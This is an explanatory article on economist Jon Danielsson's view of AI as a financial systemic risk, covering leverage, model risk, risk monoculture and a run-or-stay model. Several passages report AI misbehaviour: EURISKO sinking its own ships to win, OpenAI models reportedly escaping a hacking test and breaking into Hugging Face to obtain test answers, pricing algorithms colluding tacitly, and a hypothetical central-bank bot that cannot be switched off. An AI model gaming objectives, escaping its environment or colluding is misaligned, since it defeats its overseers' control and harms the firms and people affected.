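# Jon Danielsson on artificial intelligence as a source of financial systemic risk

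## Who is Jon Danielsson, and which ideas about risk does he bring to AI?

Jon Danielsson is an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies systemic risk, the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working. Since 2017 he has also written about artificial intelligence, by which he means computer programs that make decisions people would otherwise make. He expects banks and the authorities that supervise them to gain a good deal from AI in their daily work, but he thinks it could also make financial crises faster, more severe and perhaps more frequent. Most of his argument about crises rests on ideas about risk that he developed with colleagues well before he turned to AI.

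Danielsson, who also publishes as Jón Daníelsson, took his doctorate at Duke University in 1991. He came to LSE in 1997, according to the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering, and is now Reader in Finance there, a rank just below professor. He has also worked at the Bank of Japan and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Systemic Risk Centre's profile, *Jón Danielsson*. He directs that Centre jointly with the economist Jean-Pierre Zigrand. It opened in January 2013 with £5 million, about three quarters of it public research money, according to LSE's announcement at the time. The press often asks him about financial risk, though not always about AI. His 2022 interview with the New Statesman was about his career and his book *The Illusion of Control*.

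Danielsson's criticism of financial regulation goes back to 2001, when he, Charles Goodhart, Hyun Song Shin and four others wrote a response to the draft of Basel II, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. They argued that the rules would push banks to make the same investment decisions in a crisis, which would make it worse. In its anniversary history, the Systemic Risk Centre (2024) presents the response as a forecast that came true in 2008, and Danielsson himself attributes it to either brilliance or dumb luck. But most countries adopted Basel II only in 2008, when the crisis was already under way, so the crisis is better evidence for the mechanism the seven economists described than for harm done by Basel II itself.

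Danielsson's recurring co-authors on AI are Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann. Macrae, of the Systemic Risk Centre, has also written with him on cyber attacks and bank failures. Uthemann, who works at the Bank of Canada and is also affiliated with the Centre, has co-written most of the AI papers since 2023. Those papers carry the usual notice that the views are not the Bank's.

### What goes wrong in a crisis

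In *AI and Financial Stability*, a keynote to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Daníelsson (2025) described a systemic crisis as the disappearance of liquidity, meaning cash and whatever a firm can quickly turn into cash without a large loss. When liquidity disappears, banks stop lending, funds cannot find buyers for their assets, and firms that were recently sound may be unable to pay what they owe. He does not count flash crashes, in which prices plunge and quickly recover, as systemic.

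At the Centre's launch in 2013, he said that the same mechanisms are at work in every crisis, though the trigger differs. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann name three weaknesses: leverage, liquidity stress and opacity.

Leverage is the use of borrowed money, which economists often measure as the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 has a leverage of 10, and a 10% fall in the value of its assets wipes out its capital. Liquidity stress is the rush into cash and other safe assets once firms begin to fear for their survival. Danielsson's rule of thumb is that a bank pursues profit on 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other, when it hoards cash, refuses loans and cancels its standing orders to buy. Opacity makes the rush worse, because a lender who cannot see which borrowers hold the losses has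 reason to refuse all of them.

The list has changed slightly over the years. Daníelsson (2023) named leverage, self-preservation and complexity in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a keynote to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the whole financial system. By December 2025 he had added the switch from profit to survival. He does not claim that these ingredients predict when the next crisis will happen.

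### Roulette and poker

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) explained why a modest loss can turn into a crisis by distinguishing two kinds of risk, a distinction that has shaped nearly all of Danielsson's later work. Exogenous risk comes from shocks that originate outside the financial system, while endogenous risk comes from shocks that market participants create or amplify by reacting to events and to one another. Endogenous risk arises only when people respond to what happens around them and their responses change what happens.

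Danielsson and Shin illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened on 10 June 2000 and began to wobble violently within moments. A walker pushes slightly sideways with each step, and in a crowd walking at random those pushes should cancel out. The chance that a thousand people fall into step by accident is close to zero, and Danielsson and Shin presume the engineers ignored it for that reason. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their stance at the same moment. Their combined push moves the bridge further, and everyone adjusts again. With enough people on the bridge, walking in step becomes close to certain. In later tests, the engineers found that 156 pedestrians had little effect on the wobble, but ten more increased it sharply. The bridge stayed shut for over 18 months.

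Danielsson and Shin compare exogenous risk to roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel and an observer can learn the odds from past spins. Markets under stress are closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do.

For example, suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debt of 90, which leaves 10 of its own capital and a leverage of 10, the most its lenders allow. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 and the debt is still 90, so capital shrinks to 8 and leverage rises to 12.25. With capital of 8, the fund may hold only 80 of assets, so it must sell 18, nine times its loss.

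If the sale lowers the price by another 1%, the fund's remaining 80 of assets falls to 79.2, its capital falls to 7.2, and it has to sell a further 7.2. Other funds that own the same assets and are in the same position have to sell too. Had prices risen by 2% instead, the fund could have borrowed to buy 18 more, pushing prices up. Economists call this tendency to enlarge both booms and busts procyclicality.

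Danielsson and Shin find the pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds then used portfolio insurance, a mechanical rule for selling shares as prices fell and buying as prices rose. Formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market. The market fell by around 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, and the rule required sales of about $12 billion. The funds sold only about $4 billion, so they still had much left to sell when the market opened on Monday the 19th, the day of the crash. Danielsson and Shin see the same pattern in two episodes of 1998: the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose trades many others had copied, and the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen in two days.

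These are case histories, and Danielsson and Shin do not measure how much of each fall came from feedback and how much from bad news. They also grant that in calm markets, where traders hold different views and positions, treating risk as exogenous does little harm.

### Safe firms, unsafe system

The fund that sold 18 cut its debt when its capital fell, as a careful supervisor would want. The sale hurt everyone else who owned the same assets, but an inspector who looked only at that fund would have seen nothing wrong. On his website, Models and Risk, Danielsson calls it a fallacy of composition to think that the system is safe because every bank keeps its own risks under control.

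Regulators therefore have two jobs, which he shortens to "micro" and "macro". *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) distinguishes them by the kind of problem involved. Micro (microprudential) work concerns the daily safety and conduct of single firms: large losses on individual positions, fraud, and compliance with the rules. Similar events recur often, most objectives are written in a rulebook, and it is fairly clear whether an action worked. Macro (macroprudential) work concerns the stability of the whole system over years and decades. The events it aims to prevent are rare and mostly unique, and nobody can say with confidence which action leads to which result. Private firms also face both kinds of problem. For example, a bank's risk desk monitors daily losses, and a pension fund has to consider a collapse decades away.

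### How far risk models disagree

Both jobs rely on statistical models of risk, and Danielsson has spent much of his career testing them. Risk can't be measured directly, so an analyst has to infer it from past prices with a model, and several respectable models exist. He uses the term "model risk" to mean the possibility that these models give inconsistent estimates.

In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) measured how much six common methods of forecasting risk disagree. Using American data from 1974 to 2012, they applied each method to the same asset on the same day to forecast its value-at-risk, here the loss that the asset's owner should exceed on only one day in a hundred. They then divided the highest forecast by the lowest. If the methods agree, the ratio is close to 1.

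For the S&P 500 share index, the ratio averaged 1.76 over the whole period. It peaked at 9.52 in the 1987 crash, 4.73 in the 1998 crisis and 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007. On the worst day of 1987, the risk estimate from one standard method was more than nine times that from another. Comparing these peaks with the average somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but they are also well above the peaks in ordinary recessions, which were 2.06 in 1990 and 2.02 in 2001. In simulated portfolios, the rise from the preceding year was statistically significant for 1987, 1998 and 2008.

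A high ratio does not show which forecast is wrong, and no method was consistently the highest or the lowest. Danielsson and colleagues suspect that the forecasts diverge because crises are too rare to provide much data for the models, and because every model in common use treats risk as exogenous, as if extreme losses came from outside the markets. These models may be tolerable for a trading desk managing risk on ordinary days, but they are a poor basis for macro policy, which is meant for the days when their forecasts diverge most.

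### When people respond to the rules

More data would not entirely solve this, because the people in the data change their behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general point, now called the Lucas critique, that people's decisions depend on the rules and policies they live under, so a pattern found in old data may vanish once a policymaker acts on it. Suppose banks have seldom sold a certain bond in bad weeks. A regulator concludes from this that the bond is safe and lets banks hold it with little capital. Banks buy far more of it, and in the next bad week they all need to sell.

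Goodhart's law is closely related, and is named after Charles Goodhart, who worked with Danielsson on the Basel II response. In its popular form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, banks met the capital requirements of the first Basel accord of 1988 while holding riskier assets, and the rules encouraged them to repackage loans into securities that looked safe.

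In his ESRB keynote, Daníelsson said that such responses are usually manageable in micro regulation. They matter much more in macro policy, because most firms' reactions to severe stress can't be observed until the stress occurs.

### From the first column to the teaching chapter

Danielsson (2017) applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial intelligence and the stability of markets*, a column published on 15 November 2017 on VoxEU, a website where economists write for policymakers. He argued that AI suits risk management and routine supervision at the micro level, but that the qualities that make it useful there could destabilise the system at the macro level. The first draft of his longer paper with Macrae and Uthemann dates from the same month. The version published in 2022 added an account of how AI could go wrong if the authorities gave it macro tasks.

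Danielsson published columns on AI in quick succession from mid-2023. In July he asked which central bank tasks can safely go to AI and which should stay with people. In October he warned that the authorities' use of AI would grow by stealth, even where they preferred caution. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) drew on categories from the wider debate on AI safety, including malicious use and misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its operators intended. In his ESRB keynote on 16 November 2023, he added six questions for deciding whether an authority should hand a task to AI, such as whether there is enough data and whether a mistake would be catastrophic.

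In January 2024 he and Uthemann turned to risk monoculture, in which most institutions measure and manage risk the same way and so react alike. In two columns that July, they added that stress that once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. The formal model behind that claim appeared in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2025.

Danielsson's 2025 work contains more advice to the authorities. A February column included a proposal for central bank lending that starts automatically. In his Hong Kong keynote on 10 April, he emphasised what he calls wrong-way risk, the danger that people trust AI with the largest decisions where it is least reliable. In May, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) set out a programme for central banks, and a September piece dealt with supervisors who fall behind the firms they supervise. In October, he and Macrae wrote about the boom in AI investment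 and a possible crash. In *AI and financial stability*, presented at a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) research conference on 10 December, Daníelsson (2025) also raised a doubt about kill switches, because once firms depend on AI to operate, turning it off may cause more disruption than leaving it on.

Danielsson's newest statement of his views is *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a chapter of teaching slides updated in August 2026. It now puts cyber attacks first among four vulnerabilities. He worries that an attack could hit when markets are already short of liquidity, so that an incident banks would otherwise absorb becomes part of a crisis. He cites a case from July 2026 in which two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking abilities, escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The chapter also narrows the concern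 about the AI investment boom to banks that hold AI debt which supervisors cannot easily see, because if shareholders paid for the boom, they would bear most of the losses from a crash.

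## Why does he expect AI to do well at routine supervision and badly at preventing crises?

Danielsson's fullest answer is in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a 2022 paper with Macrae and Uthemann. The paper starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's rule of thumb that AI performs best when a single decision-maker has a fixed goal, fixed rules and a limited set of possible moves, and worse the further a task departs from those conditions.

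The board game Go comes close to the ideal. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself, and within 48 hours was better than any human. Self-play works because both players want only to win, so the program can play both sides. Nobody can simulate a financial market that way, because banks, traders and governments want different things, newcomers keep arriving, and some players can change the rules.

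### Why routine work suits AI

Checking whether banks follow the rules is like a game in that it has written objectives and many similar cases. The rulebook is increasingly machine-readable. Banks also report often, so staff can soon spot and correct the software's bad decisions. The data are messy, since two parties to a trade may record it under different codes, but Daníelsson and colleagues expect that problem to fade.

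Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe how a supervisor could use such a system to translate the rulebook into formal logic to find contradictions and gaps, simulate misconduct that no rule yet covers, and give banks routine advice on compliance. Human supervisors would check its decisions closely at first, and their corrections would help train it.

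In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* (July 2023), Danielsson arranged tasks on a scale from easiest to hardest for AI. He put enforcing rules and running payment systems at the easy end. In the middle he put forecasting and adjusting banks' capital and liquidity buffers. Economists with doctorates do this work, and he thought AI might come to outperform them. He gave humans the advantage only at the hard end, in events such as a financial crisis that a central banker may face once in a career.

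Adjusting buffers is often macro work, so this scale does not quite match the 2022 paper's division between micro and macro. The scale depends more on how often something similar has happened before.

### Three obstacles to preventing crises

One obstacle is the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose a central bank is considering whether to lend to hedge funds in a panic, which it has never done. Software trained on earlier panics has data only on how funds behaved without such loans. Their behaviour with the loans would depend on what they believed about the offer, such as how long it would last and whether asking for money would look like weakness. Prices and trades reveal such beliefs only indirectly. Daníelsson and colleagues conclude that the software would need a causal model drawn from economic theory, as well as patterns from the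 data.

Danielsson and Uthemann later narrowed this claim. Authorities have tried many policies, and where the training data include those attempts, AI can learn how people reacted and so overcome the Lucas critique. It cannot do so for a policy that nobody has tried.

Useful data are also scarce, even though the financial industry records almost every trade. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, according to a database that the economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia maintain for the International Monetary Fund. Pooling data from many countries helps less than it might, because a global crisis such as that of 2008 appears in many countries' records but is really a single event.

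Law and habit make the shortage of data worse. A bank may keep the copyright in the data it reports, so its supervisor can use the data to check compliance but not to study the wider system. Authorities are also reluctant to share data with one another, especially across borders. In 2008 the danger from structured credit (securities built from pools of loans) was visible only in the total for the whole market, which nobody had. Even with complete data, an analyst would be unsure which of the countless series mattered until the crisis had begun.

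The remaining obstacle is that someone has to tell the software what to aim for. To show why this is difficult, Daníelsson and colleagues use the American subprime mortgages at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The whole subprime market was worth less than $1.2 trillion. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. Actual losses were much smaller, yet they brought the financial system close to collapse. On 19 October 1987, by contrast, American shares lost about $600 billion in a day, with practically no effect on the real economy.

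An AI instructed to prevent losses above a certain size would have missed the danger in 2008. The subprime losses mattered because they exposed weaknesses and links between firms that nobody had known about, and nobody can write a rule against something unknown. But a general instruction such as "keep the financial system stable" leaves open whose losses matter most. Central banks also stay vague on purpose about whom they would rescue, so that banks cannot count on a rescue, and software with a precise objective could not be vague like this.

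Human officials work out their goals as a crisis develops. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the German central banker Hjalmar Schacht, who helped stop the 1923 hyperinflation with a short squeeze, forcing people who had bet on a fall in price to buy at a loss. In 1992 the Swedish central bank devised a way to separate banks' good assets from their bad ones. In the worst crises, ministers take charge because only they have the legitimacy to suspend a law or move large sums from one group to another. But these successes were picked with hindsight, and officials have also improvised badly.

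### How trust moves from small tasks to large ones

Danielsson doubts that the authorities will confine AI to routine work, even if it is poorly suited to crises. To explain why, he and his co-authors invented BoB, the Bank of England Bot, a character in VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*.

BoB starts with data gathering, forecasting and supervision, and does them well and cheaply. It also helps in a liquidity crisis, when officials have only hours or days to act and must understand the situation quickly. After years of good results, the central bank gives it more important work and puts less effort into backup plans. Then, in a crisis, BoB does something unacceptable, and officials find that switching it off would endanger systems that depend on it. The column ends by predicting that a BoB in charge of macro policy will need a kill switch but probably won't get one.

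Danielsson (2022) discusses BoB in chapter 12 of *The Illusion of Control*, "All about BoB: Robots and the Future of Risk". The book as a whole criticises regulators for relying on measurements of past risk, which Danielsson compares to driving by the rear-view mirror. Quinn (2023), reviewing it in *Book Review*, gives the example of the European Central Bank's indicator of stress in the financial system, which showed a very low risk of crisis just before 2008 and a very high one when the crisis was over. A bot that learned only from the same history would share this weakness.

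Danielsson does not think it would be enough for AI to advise while people decide. An adviser that offers one sensible option and one disastrous option has in effect made the decision. In his Hong Kong keynote, he added that promises never to use AI for a particular task usually aren't credible if using it would save a lot of money. He expects an AI version of the Peter principle, the observation that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

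His evidence for this creeping trust is mostly analogies, such as computers that land aircraft and robots that assist in surgery. But people came to trust those machines because they worked well, so the analogies don't show that people accept automation for jobs it cannot do. Danielsson and Uthemann's evidence about the authorities is anecdotal, and in 2024 it pointed to modest uses such as routine forecasting and basic data processing.

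Danielsson's favourite example of misplaced trust is EURISKO, an AI program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in wargame tournaments in the 1980s. It defeated its human opponents by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet more manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each victory, but stopped it only by telling Lenat that he was unwelcome. A human admiral knows without a rule that sinking one's own ships is unacceptable, but EURISKO's only objective was to win a game in which lost ships had no crews. Danielsson fears that AI in charge of financial stability would one day sacrifice real banks in a similar way to meet its objective.

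Danielsson and Uthemann note that ChatGPT gives a sensible answer when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships, but the EURISKO story was probably in its training data. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of how modern AI behaves. According to Danielsson, the OpenAI models broke in to get the answers to the test they were taking. They were far more capable than EURISKO, but they too met a narrow objective in a way no one intended.

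Growing trust in AI and scarce data on crises together create what Danielsson calls AI wrong-way risk. In banking, wrong-way risk means an exposure that grows as it becomes more dangerous, such as insurance against a market crash from a firm that the crash would bankrupt. People come to trust AI on ordinary days, when there is plenty of data and it does well. They then rely on it in an extreme event, about which it has learned least and for which its record on ordinary days gives little information. AI also often gives a confident answer when it has little to base it on, which increases the danger, so Danielsson and Uthemann want such systems to report how accurate their estimates are.

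### Six criteria for handing over a task

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding how far an authority should use AI, and rate seven groups of tasks against them. *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor* (Danielsson, 2024) restates the criteria as plain questions. The table below gives the ratings for one group of routine tasks and one group of crisis tasks.

| Criterion | Question | Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil |
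|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Rare |
| Mutability | How far can the rules change along the way? | Very low | Full |
| Objectives | Can someone state them clearly? | Clear | Complex |
| Authority | Does one body decide alone? | Single | Multiple |
| Responsibility | Is it clear who answers for mistakes? | Mostly clear | Often unclear |
| Consequences | How bad is a mistake? | Small | Severe |

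Software that checks payments for fraud can draw on many past cases, the definition of fraud seldom changes, and staff can release a payment blocked by mistake. By contrast, when Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, few banks of its size had failed before. The Swiss government used emergency powers to change the rules over a weekend, and several authorities had to agree on a plan while weighing the interests of depositors, shareholders and taxpayers. A global crisis is even harder for AI, because relevant data may not exist and responsibility may remain unclear even afterwards.

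The ratings are the two economists' own judgements, and the economists give no rule for combining them, so it is unclear how many bad ratings should rule AI out. The criteria also describe the task rather than the software, so most of the ratings would stay the same with a better model, and a newly recruited human official would face the same difficulties.

### What still holds against the AI of 2026

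Some of Danielsson's claims were about the AI of the time. In slides from 2019, he and his colleagues said that AI could not reason about things it had not seen or apply experience from one field to another. In the 2022 paper, they wrote that understanding causes and spotting threats that had not yet done harm were well beyond the systems of the time. That is no longer true of the leading models. In the July 2026 test, the OpenAI models found a real software flaw that the software's makers did not know about and worked out how to exploit it.

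Danielsson's assessment has changed as well, though unevenly. In the teaching slides *Financial Risk Forecasting*, Danielsson (2024) listed among AI's strengths that it can use game theory to become better than humans at dealing with humans. In April 2024 he told central bankers that AI extrapolates badly because it lacks causal models. In December 2025 he still considered AI poor at intuition, by which he means finding a useful parallel in a seemingly unrelated field. Current models draw such parallels readily, so this objection now looks dated too.

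In 2023 Danielsson claimed that AI cannot explain itself. By December 2025 he called its ability to do so limited but improving. Current models can give reasons in plain language and answer follow-up questions, which helps a supervisor challenge a recommendation. But a convincing explanation may not match the process that produced the recommendation, so his objection is weaker than it was but still partly applies.

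Writing down an objective has also become easier. In 2022 Daníelsson and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone could direct AI with an abstract goal such as keeping the system safe. Officials can now give a language model that goal in ordinary words and correct it as events unfold. They still have to decide whose losses matter most, which is a political choice no matter how good the model is.

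Other claims do not depend on how capable AI is. The most important is that nobody knows how banks and governments will react to extreme stress. In a column republished by Naked Capitalism as *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), Danielsson suspects "they do not even know themselves". No model can look up a decision that a bank's board or a finance minister has not yet made. Better software would also not remove legal limits on sharing data or the need for someone with the authority to suspend a law.

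Human officials don't know how others will react either. Danielsson granted in 2017 that any entity, human or AI, can grasp only a small part of the financial system, and in 2023 that people make mistakes more often than AI does. He sees value in human decision-makers because their range of backgrounds and views makes group decisions more robust, and because a parliament can question them and an employer can dismiss them. These are good reasons to leave the final decisions in a crisis to people, but much weaker reasons to keep AI out of the analysis.

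The 2022 paper suggested that the problems would probably persist however the technology developed, and recommended rejecting AI for macro policy wherever those problems became relevant. By 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann thought that a future AI able to understand how people think could be invaluable in resolving a crisis.

### Can machine learning predict crises?

Economists have trained models to predict crises despite the shortage of examples. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction*, applied machine learning to data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of their methods predicted crises better than logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, on data the models had not seen. The most important warning signs were rapid credit growth and a flat or inverted yield curve, meaning that long-term interest rates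 are close to or below short-term ones.

This suggests that crises are less unique than Danielsson's argument sometimes implies. His own work also suggests this, since he and his co-authors have found that low market volatility is a useful predictor of crises, and he believes that every crisis shares the same mechanisms.

Danielsson doubts that AI can predict crises, partly because of false alarms. He and Uthemann argue that the financial system is so complex that a program scanning it for threats would produce a great many warnings, most of them wrong. As a hypothetical example, 430 years of data from typical OECD countries would contain 10 crisis years, at a rate of one year in 43. A model that catches 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years would produce 8 correct warnings and 42 false ones, so only about one warning in six would be right.

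In his 2026 chapter, Danielsson adds that weaknesses build up over many years, governments are seldom willing to accept costs now to prevent a crisis that may never come, and trouble appears where no one is looking. He concludes that AI would have no inherent advantage in ending crises, even if it had all the data and research.

That is a strong argument against hoping to predict when and where the next crisis will start. It is less convincing against a more modest use, such as raising banks' capital buffers during a credit boom. A false alarm would then reduce lending somewhat, which may be acceptable if banks are better prepared when a warning turns out to be right. In July 2023, Danielsson himself thought AI might come to outperform people at adjusting those buffers, among other tasks.

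## How could AI make financial crises faster and more severe?

Much of the economic damage in a crisis comes from banks trying to save themselves. In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* (2024), Danielsson argues that banks follow a rule the economist A. D. Roy described in 1952, which is to earn as much as possible without going bankrupt. The rule explains why a bank that seeks profit on 999 days out of 1,000 will accept large losses on the remaining day to get cash.

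If a crisis occurs once every 43 years, or roughly every 10,750 trading days, and one day in a thousand is a day of acute panic, each crisis has about eleven such days. A risk model fitted to the other days relies on data from when banks were behaving quite differently. One participant said "We used the models until we didn't" at an event Danielsson organised for people who had held senior posts in 2008.

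When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to run or stay. A bank that runs sells assets, calls in loans and withdraws funding from others, while one that stays keeps lending and may buy what others are selling. Running is the right choice if a crisis follows, but a bank that sells at panic prices before a quick recovery loses money unnecessarily. Whether a crisis follows depends largely on how many banks run, so each bank that runs gives the others more reason to do the same. Economists call this strategic complementarity.

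Acting early also limits losses. In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune with heavy borrowing, could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral. The banks held large blocks of the same shares, so the first to sell got the best prices. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, according to Danielsson's 2026 slides, while Credit Suisse and Nomura hesitated, held lengthy meetings, and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

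Archegos shows why a bank would want faster decisions, although it did not set off a systemic crisis and people made both the fast and the slow decisions. Danielsson says that the treasury, the department that manages a bank's cash and funding, is already one of the largest users of AI in banking. If software there decides whether to run or stay, the bank will not have to wait for a long meeting before acting.

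### Why AI systems might run together

A market under stress steadies when some firms want to buy what others are selling. Danielsson fears that AI will leave fewer such buyers because it encourages risk monoculture, in which firms judge and respond to risk in the same way. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and a few others supply most financial data. In December 2025 he called these "dual oligopolies", naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for models and Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P for data. Models that anyone can download make firms less dependent on a vendor, but he thinks they add little variety because their developers train them on much the same data.

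Even firms that build their own AI systems may end up with similar ones. Daníelsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that AI is better than people at finding the best available method, so firms will settle on a small set of similar techniques. These will work well most of the time and fail in the same circumstances. Good results in calm years will also lead firms to trust the systems more and take more risk. Both effects are procyclical, meaning they enlarge the boom and then the bust.

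If supervisors use the same models as the banks, they will miss the same weaknesses. When their analysis agrees with the banks', they may take that as evidence that nothing is wrong.

In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which trade on statistical rules, held similar positions. When some of them sold, the others lost money and had to sell too. Danielsson treats the episode as a precedent. It shows that the danger is real, but also that people can create a monoculture without AI, so the question is whether AI makes the danger worse.

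Danielsson thinks AI could make crises faster and more severe partly because AI systems can coordinate without communicating. When one system withdraws money, prices move, and other systems treat the move as information and follow. If the systems keep learning, they also train on each other's actions. Danielsson calls this stigmergic coordination, a term from biology for the way ants organise themselves by responding to trails other ants have left.

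His evidence is a study of pricing algorithms by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them by temporarily cutting their own prices. Dou and colleagues later found that learning programs in simulated trading similarly coordinated their trades to earn excess profits.

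These experiments show that programs can coordinate without communicating. They are weaker evidence about crises, because the programs learned by playing the same game a very large number of times, and crises are rare. The simpler version of Danielsson's argument, in which systems react to the same falling price, does not depend on such learning.

### A model of run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann model this choice mathematically in their 2025 paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. In their model, many investors decide at the same time whether to run or stay. The strength of the financial system, θ (theta), is the share of investors whose exit it can absorb. A crisis happens if the share who run is greater than θ.

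Staying costs an investor c and brings a benefit b only if there is no crisis, where b is larger than c. An investor who stays ends up with b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one. An investor who gets out ends up with zero. Human investors who try to run get out in time with probability p, and those who fail get the same payoff as if they had stayed. AI investors who try to run always get out in time. The share of investors who use AI is μ (mu).

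Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has a private estimate of it, called a signal, and runs if the signal is below some cutoff. Staying is worth b times the chance of survival, minus c. An investor whose signal is at the cutoff is indifferent between staying and running, so they must think the chance of survival is c/b.

This determines how many people run when the system is exactly on the border between survival and crisis. Provided that investors know nothing about θ beyond their signals, the chance of survival as seen from the cutoff equals the share of investors whose signals fall below the cutoff when the system is on the border. So a share c/b of investors try to run. The humans among them succeed with probability p and the AI investors always do, which gives the level of strength below which a crisis occurs:

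θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. At the border, 50 investors in every 100 try to run.

| Share of AI investors (μ) | Investors per 100 who get out | Crisis threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.30 |
| Half | 15 humans and 25 AI | 0.40 |
| All | 50 | 0.50 |

A system with a strength (θ) of 0.45 would survive the shock if all its investors were human, but fail if they all used AI. If θ were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% to 50%.

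The model isolates one effect of AI, which is to multiply the threshold by at most 1/p. This effect is large where people are slow to get out and very small where they already get out in time. Better analysis makes no difference, because sharper signals move AI investors' cutoff closer to the border, but the same share of them still run when the system is at the border.

The formula leaves out several parts of Danielsson's wider argument. It assumes that investors' errors are independent, so there is no monoculture. It also assumes that AI investors get out no matter how many others are running, although at Archegos being fast was an advantage only because other banks were slow. Finally, the model does not include time. Speed appears only as a better chance of getting out, so the model can show that AI makes crises more likely but not that it makes them shorter.

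### Minutes instead of days

In *AI financial crises* (VoxEU, July 2024), Danielsson and Uthemann give a separate argument for why stress could unfold in minutes or hours. They argue that AI can quickly analyse a complicated situation and act on it at once, and that the first to act loses least.

Danielsson's 2026 slides give a more cautious timetable. In it, AI systems react to news within seconds and withdraw cash within minutes or hours. Demands for collateral and strains at clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, develop over hours to days, and the official response takes days to weeks. So by his own account, only the opening stages of a crisis would take minutes. Those stages may be enough to cause the damage, because withdrawing early makes more sense for a system that predicts official help will come too late. Danielsson also worries that AI will act on weaker warning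 signs than people do, so a false alarm could lead many firms to pull out at the same time.

People also react faster than they used to. In March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). In the model, p may already be high for large depositors, which leaves less room for AI to raise it.

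Danielsson expects AI to lower volatility on ordinary days but produce "fatter tails", meaning that extreme losses become more likely. When a shock is small, the profitable response is to absorb it or trade against it. In his February 2025 column, *AI and stability*, he expects AI systems to reach that conclusion quickly and stop prices from falling far. When a shock threatens bankruptcy, he expects them all to sell. A supervisor who watched only daily volatility would conclude that AI had made the system safer. The calm could also add to the danger by encouraging firms to borrow more.

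### Cyberattacks and the investment boom

In his recent work Danielsson has added two possible triggers. One is a cyberattack when the system is already under stress, as it was on 16 March 2020, during the pandemic rush for cash, or on 1 October 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed. If a bank's payment fails to arrive on a calm day, people assume a computer fault, but in a panic they may assume the bank has run out of money.

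A hostile state can time an attack for a period of financial stress, which is visible in the interest rates banks pay for funding, or create that stress with a convincing fake report that a bank is failing. On 7 July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) also warned that AI-enabled cyber threats could endanger the whole financial system, according to Bank of Finland governor Rehn in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats*.

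The other trigger is a collapse of the AI investment boom. Danielsson worries about this mainly where banks hold AI debt that supervisors cannot easily see. He and Macrae also argued in *Of AI bubbles and crashes* (VoxEU, October 2025) that bubbles in new technology can do lasting good.

In January 2026 the BIS (2026) reported that AI firms would have to rely less on their own cash flow and more on debt, with a fast-growing share coming from private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). It still described the risks to stability as moderate. By June the BIS was warning that stress could spread through these funds, as Axios reported in *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Some funds had already sold assets to repay investors who asked for their money back.

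In his slides, Danielsson counts losses at funds, insurers and bondholders among those that stay with the investors. The BIS warning is a reason to doubt this, because a fund that has to sell assets to repay its investors can set off the feedback between sales and prices that he has described since 2002.

### Is AI just another trading technology?

Some commentators see AI as the latest of many innovations that have changed financial services without altering how the financial system works. The closest precedent is high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, and no banking crisis followed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules moving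 together, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

Danielsson replies in *AI and stability* that earlier technologies informed human decision-makers, whereas AI makes decisions itself. This is unconvincing for high-frequency trading, because those programs have always traded without human approval.

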